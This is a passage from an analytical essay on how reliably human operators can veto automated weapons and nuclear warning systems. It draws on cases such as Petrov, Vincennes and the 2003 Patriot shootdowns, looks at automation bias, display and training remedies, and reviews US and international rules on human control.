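Historians and journalists picked these cases for their outcomes. Petrov and Arkhipov became famous because a nuclear war did not happen, and the shootdowns because people died or nearly did. Most ordinary cases are missing, such as the more than 3,700 routine missile conferences that American duty officers held in eighteen months and the hundreds of false tracks that Patriot crews ignored or waited out in 2003. A fair estimate of how often a human veto works would have to count those too.

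Even serious incidents can be almost unknown. The Soviet Union apparently had its own accident with a training tape in the 1970s, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which gives no further details. Podvig says that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have become known through memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Scouras, who studies nuclear risk at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, considers historical cases essential but not sufficient for estimating the chance of nuclear use.

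The worst failures may also leave no one to record them. If every failed nuclear veto led to a war that left no historians, surviving histories would contain only successes, whether vetoes worked 99 percent of the time or 10 percent. But many failures, such as one torpedo fired at a destroyer or one missile launched by mistake, would probably leave witnesses. No such case is known, which is evidence that the safeguards have worked, at least against smaller failures.

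Knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov would have made the same choice for the same reasons, but people would now describe him as the officer who ignored a warning with the highest reliability rating because of a gut feeling. The captain of USS Stark lost his command for waiting, while the captain of USS Vincennes kept his after firing. Each might have been right if the aircraft he faced had been what he thought it was.

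The Navy's investigation of Gettysburg, as quoted by Ubiratã Online, found that the decisions to shoot were wrong when judged against "the totality of information available" to the captain. That is a demanding standard for someone with two minutes to decide, because the available information includes things nobody had told him. The investigation also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. It would be fairer to judge him by what he knew and what he could have found out before he had to choose.

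Investigators also tend to focus on the people closest to the accident. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Navy's report on Vincennes and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He suggests that boards of inquiry, whose members are mostly military operators, avoid implicating senior procurement officials. If so, the written record overstates the role of individuals in failures, much as popular stories overstate their role in successes.

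The most serious problem with the comparison is that neither famous refusal was a veto over an automatic launch. Podvig counts at least three levels of command above Petrov's center and is certain that one of them would have recognized the alarm as false. Arkhipov restrained a human captain. The Patriot crews of 2003 came much closer to supervising a weapon that can fire by itself, and their record includes two fatal shootdowns and two little-known refusals. Petrov's success is no reason to expect the same from an operator who has a minute to stop an automatic missile battery.

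### Luck and prudence

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po, thinks that scholars have given too little attention to luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and that governments have failed to learn from past crises how limited their control was. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he adds that scholarship on nuclear war suffers from a "survivability bias," in which scholars are tempted to conclude that catastrophe could not have happened because it did not.

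Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, gives the main reply. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful and responsible. He thought none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use, and many were not close at all.

His survey is useful against loose claims that the world has repeatedly been seconds from destruction, but it is weaker evidence about the future. If each of the 49 episodes had carried a 6 percent chance of nuclear use, all 49 would still have ended without it about one time in twenty. At 1 percent each, that would happen about three times in five. At 6 percent, another twelve episodes would be slightly more likely than not to include nuclear use. The details of each case can support a lower figure, which the count of peaceful outcomes is not enough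 to establish by itself.

People also disagree about the details. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss and whether particular cases were close calls. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that scholars still do not agree on what caused the First World War, and that it is even harder to explain why a war did not happen. Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, lists deterrence, the limited military usefulness of nuclear weapons, a taboo against using them, and luck as possible explanations, and dismisses none of them.

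Luck and prudence are not strict alternatives. Kalanyos finds in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that experiencing nuclear luck can make leaders more careful. Some of the caution Tertrais credits may therefore have come from earlier lucky escapes.

One way to tell luck from control in a particular case is to ask whether the outcome would still have been safe if a detail nobody chose had been different. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. According to Katzenstein, three safety mechanisms on one of them failed, and only a fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion. That switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years. Engineers had installed it on purpose, but it worked that day partly by chance. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American drone, which was saved by a malfunction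 rather than by anyone's judgment. According to Ubiratã Online, the ship's missiles never arrived because its radar malfunctioned.

Petrov's decision was partly lucky, since different clouds over Montana might have produced hundreds of false missiles instead of five. Luck also played a part on the submarine B-59, where a signalman got stuck in a hatch and delayed the captain's dive. The rejection of the November 1979 alarm depended much less on such accidents. That alarm showed a massive attack, the kind most likely to convince an officer, and people at several posts still rejected it because the satellites and radars showed nothing.

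## What can make a human refusal more likely to work?

Better displays and practice with a faulty machine have the most experimental support as ways to help people refuse when they should. A weapon that holds fire by default also helps, although the captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg had such weapons and chose to fire. Most of the remedies take seconds or attention that a crew may need in a real attack.

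### Making the weapon wait

A default of not firing protects against an operator who is slow, absent or confused about what the system will do next. It would have prevented the Patriot launch that killed Nathan White in 2003, if the officer at the command post meant only to get ready.

The Army has since changed the default for some targets. Patriot crews must use manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, according to an Army manual cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and typically use the automatic one.

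This rule has a serious gap, because the machine's label determines which mode the crew may use. In 2003 Patriot labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. It also reported a ballistic missile where there was only an F/A-18 or nothing. The looser rule for missiles would have applied in both cases, so the manual-mode requirement would not have protected either aircraft. A control that requires consent for every launch, such as the Army's later Weapon Safe setting, avoids this problem.

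Requiring an operator's consent does little to prevent a mistaken launch if the operator approves without checking the target. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study of automation bias for Georgetown University, write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Brookings cites a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, in which the operator in the F/A-18 shootdown approved the launch "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him." This conflicts with Hawley's account of an automatic launch. If Lewis is right, the crew already had the safer default of requiring human approval, and it did not prevent the shootdown.

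### Buying time

More time helps a person who has something to check, but a crew usually has to accept more risk to get it. Lewis suggests that machines should take that risk where possible. An unmanned vehicle that seems to be under attack could hold fire, or move closer to see whether the threat is real, because nobody would die if its operators were wrong. He calls this "tactical patience." It works less well for a Patriot battery, which has soldiers in its control van and may be defending a town.

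The 2003 war gives a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose each of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged would have killed five people, and that an extra check before every launch would have prevented nine in ten mistaken shots. Three airmen died in such shots, so the check would have saved 2.7 lives on average. The missiles threatened 45 lives, so the check would have been worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of intercepting each missile by less than 6 percentage points. Pressing a tab to see the target's speed might be quick enough to stay under that limit, but waiting for an Air Force controller's permission probably would not be.

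National leaders can buy far more time by relying on submarines to retaliate, at the price of perhaps losing the land-based missiles.

### Showing what the machine knows

Several crews had the power to refuse but did not know the state of their own equipment. The large screens on Vincennes did not show that the airliner was climbing, and the new watch on Gettysburg did not know that the IFF was failing. The Navy's experimental 1990s display, which plotted a contact's recent altitude, is the best evidence that a better screen can help crews without making them hesitate over real threats.

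A pilot who does not know what an aircraft's software is doing may not know what to override. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to keep the aircraft from stalling. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well, according to Kahn and colleagues. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American safety investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed they would.

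Designers can also show people too much. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft while receiving so many alerts that they had great difficulty working out what was wrong. Hawley argues that automation in weapons similarly gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. A useful display for an air-defense crew might therefore show only a few extra facts, such as whether the contact is climbing, when the IFF last worked, and whether a launcher will fire by itself.

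Showing an operator how uncertain a machine's output is can be harder than showing its settings. Petrov's console gave the false alarm the highest reliability rating, so a confidence score would only have made it more persuasive. A score helps if the software is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90 percent, but designers can establish that only for situations they have tested. An operator would often learn more from seeing that one sensor's readings conflict with the others.

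### Similar machines, different habits

Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic modes, so Kahn and colleagues compared them to find out how much the organization using the system matters.

Navy crews can use any combination of Aegis's automatic identification settings. One sends IFF queries to contacts in a chosen area, another assigns labels, and a third removes clutter such as weather from the screen. Patriot has a single automatic identification mode, and Hawley calls its automatic firing feature "mostly an all-or-none operating mode."

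On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Army guidance from 2002, by contrast, made automatic mode the default in combat for the two soldiers in a Patriot van. The Army's training emphasized quick reactions and trust in the system, while a Navy manual warned sailors that their equipment might be wrong.

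Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organization's rules and training can encourage or reduce automation bias, even when the technology is similar. They use Vincennes to show the limits of the Navy's approach, and they do not claim that the Navy solved the problem. Gettysburg shot down an American jet a month after their study appeared.

The comparison cannot show how much the Navy's habits help. Patriot's two fatal mistakes killed three people and Vincennes alone killed 290, but those totals depend heavily on which aircraft happened to be in the sky. A fair test would compare the two services' mistakes with the number of ambiguous contacts each had to judge. The mistakes also differed in kind, because Patriot crews trusted the machine and the crew of Vincennes trusted one another. Adding people gives a crew more chances to catch the machine's errors, but it also adds human reports that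 may be wrong.

### Practice with a machine that is wrong

Training people on machine errors directly addresses automation bias. Lecturing people about the bias is not enough, since Skitka's students still followed nearly half of the wrong instructions after learning about it.

Hawley wants crews to work through hard cases over a long period, so that they learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. The Army moves Patriot operators to other jobs too soon for that, so it would have to lengthen their postings, which would cost money and reduce flexibility.

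Simulators also have limits. People most need to intervene in extreme and unusual situations, which Hawley thinks are the hardest to reproduce. Raytheon's trainer, for example, could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks. Instructors could insert such tracks into the real equipment instead, but test data on live screens caused NORAD's worst false alarm.

Drivers get far less preparation than soldiers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers could misuse Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and a written summary that owners could skip. Four months later, American regulators opened an investigation into the update. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users of automated systems, with new qualifications when a system changes, though this would suit a missile crew better than millions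 of drivers.

Crews also need practice with real attacks that look odd, so that they do not learn to dismiss everything unusual.

### An objection that someone has to answer

Gettysburg's crew had trained in forceful backup, the Navy's duty to speak up, but people with correct information still failed to stop the captain.

A rule could also require the captain, before firing, to repeat any objection aloud and either check the fact behind it or explain why it did not matter. Under that rule, someone on Vincennes would have asked the officer who suspected an airliner what he had seen, and he could have answered that the aircraft was climbing.

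The harm from mistaken objections depends on whether an objection blocks the shot or only delays it. Suppose ten people can object, and each wrongly does so in one real attack out of a hundred. At least one of them will object in about 10 percent of real attacks. The ship would go undefended in those attacks if any objection blocked the shot, but it would usually lose only a few seconds if the captain just had to answer the objection before firing.

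There is little direct evidence for such a rule. The Navy's stress research found that teams did better when members volunteered information, but that finding is more about speaking up than about answering. The rule would also not help a Patriot crew whose members are all looking at the same incorrect display.

### Can people supervise these systems at all?

Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "a tractable issue." They think well-chosen technical and human safeguards offer the best chance of reducing the danger, though they accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

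Hawley is more pessimistic. He wrote that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation." People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens, and automation takes away the routine work that would have prepared them to handle an emergency. He no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for such a job.

He says current systems are in a "dangerous middle ground," a phrase he takes from the design expert Donald Norman. They are not reliable enough to run alone, but people are poorly placed to step in when they fail. He still recommends better training and wants engineers to test prototypes with expert operators while the design can be changed. He expects these measures to make accidents less likely, but not to eliminate them.

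His doubts apply most strongly to an operator who is on the loop and has seconds to act, and much less to the American warning officers of 1979 and 1980, who had minutes to compare sensors. When nobody can check a target in the time available, training cannot make the operator's veto meaningful, and the real decision belongs to the commander who chooses when and where to switch on the automatic mode.

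### One verdict from many sensors

AI could change these conditions by combining evidence that people used to compare for themselves. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes software that merges feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors, and assigns targets to weapons. Ukraine's Delta system already does part of this. CSIS expects such software to select and engage targets without a human in the loop soon.

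CSIS favors moving faster in this direction because people cannot keep up with the data. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities. A crew that had to examine every contact by hand would miss many real attacks. CSIS also wants careful evaluation of the software, including tools that trace how a model reached its decision.

Combining sensor readings into a single verdict can hide disagreement that would give a person reason to refuse. In November 1979, officers rejected a warning of an attack that was only simulated because the sensors that sent data directly to their posts showed nothing. If their screens had shown only an estimate that an attack was 98 percent likely, they would have had to search for the conflicting data.

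Merging can also make false agreement more common. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on about one day in 10,000. Now suppose one program processes both signals, and on one day in 1,000 it makes a mistake that shows an attack on both. False agreement will then occur on about 11 days in 10,000, and the program will cause 10 of them.

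The same kind of software could catch mistakes sooner. It could have warned the crew of Vincennes that the reported descent contradicted the radar, or compared Gettysburg's "missile" with the list of jets waiting to land on the carrier. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warn that automation bias could lead to unintended escalation, but they also think that automation, used properly, could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

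Whether leaders would get that time depends on how their organizations use it. If software cuts the assessment of a warning from four minutes to one, the President gains three minutes only if nobody makes the deadline earlier. An air-defense commander might use the saved time to fire sooner.

AI is also weaker in situations its training data did not cover. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that real battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, because no country has recorded a real nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to use simulated attacks, and a program trained on them might be especially likely to mistake a stray exercise, like the one in November 1979, for a real attack.

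The most promising compromise is to let software search for contradictions while officers get at least one sensor feed that doesn't pass through it. The software's explanations would be useful, but they would not be independent evidence. The separate feed would cost money and take up the officers' attention, and they would need regular practice in reading it.

### What the rules require

Official demands for a human decision are older than the current interest in AI. Hawley quotes an American law from the late 1980s that barred work on certain missile defenses that could fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." Air-defense systems such as Patriot have worked under a similar requirement for "positive human control." He writes that nobody clearly defined that phrase and that the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems.

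Recent rules on nuclear weapons are also brief. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement is not a treaty. A month later, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI.

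The current US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in January 2023, requires designs that let the people who command or operate a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when deciding whether to use force. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions off. The policy also requires evidence that a weapon performs well under realistic conditions.

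| Rule | Where a person must take part | Evidence the person must have | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None specified | Implied for national leaders |
| American law on AI and nuclear weapons, 2024 | Carrying out the President's decision | None specified | None added for officers, who must carry out lawful orders |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems that use AI | None specified | Implied by "human control" |
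| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The use of force, at an "appropriate" level | The system's status | Operators can switch functions off |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for the decision. The directive comes closest to requiring a usable veto, because it covers what operators can see as well as whether they are present. But it does not require independent evidence, and an accurate status display would not have shown the crew that shot down the Tornado that their target was an aircraft.

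The directive also leaves open when a person must exercise judgment. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of humans "in or on the loop" wrongly implies constant supervision, and that the important judgment comes when someone authorizes force before deploying the weapon. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, especially where communications may fail, but it does not give anyone a chance to react if an airliner appears afterwards.

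The directive mostly does not cover warning systems because it excludes systems that are not weapons. It probably would not cover a program that wrongly reported a nuclear attack to the President but could not fire anything. CSIS wants to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands weapons and directs forces. That would cover more of the chain, though a program that only advises people might remain a borderline case.

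An earlier American rule did cover nuclear warning. Guidance issued in October 2024 alongside a national security memorandum prohibited using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing the President's nuclear decisions. That wording would have protected the role of an American officer in Petrov's position. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex that may do so.

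The new memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed." Stopping a missile before launch would meet this definition, but so might repairing the software after a shootdown. The White House deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed in early September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 requirements are the latest available.

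Congress may add requirements for human oversight. A proposal in the U.S. Senate (2026) would make it policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight." In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed draft language requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Continuous oversight would be closer to a veto than responsibility is, because a commander can be responsible for a shot he had no time to stop.

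Even a well-written rule works only if people follow it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on military AI projects, including weapons that recognize targets. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines.
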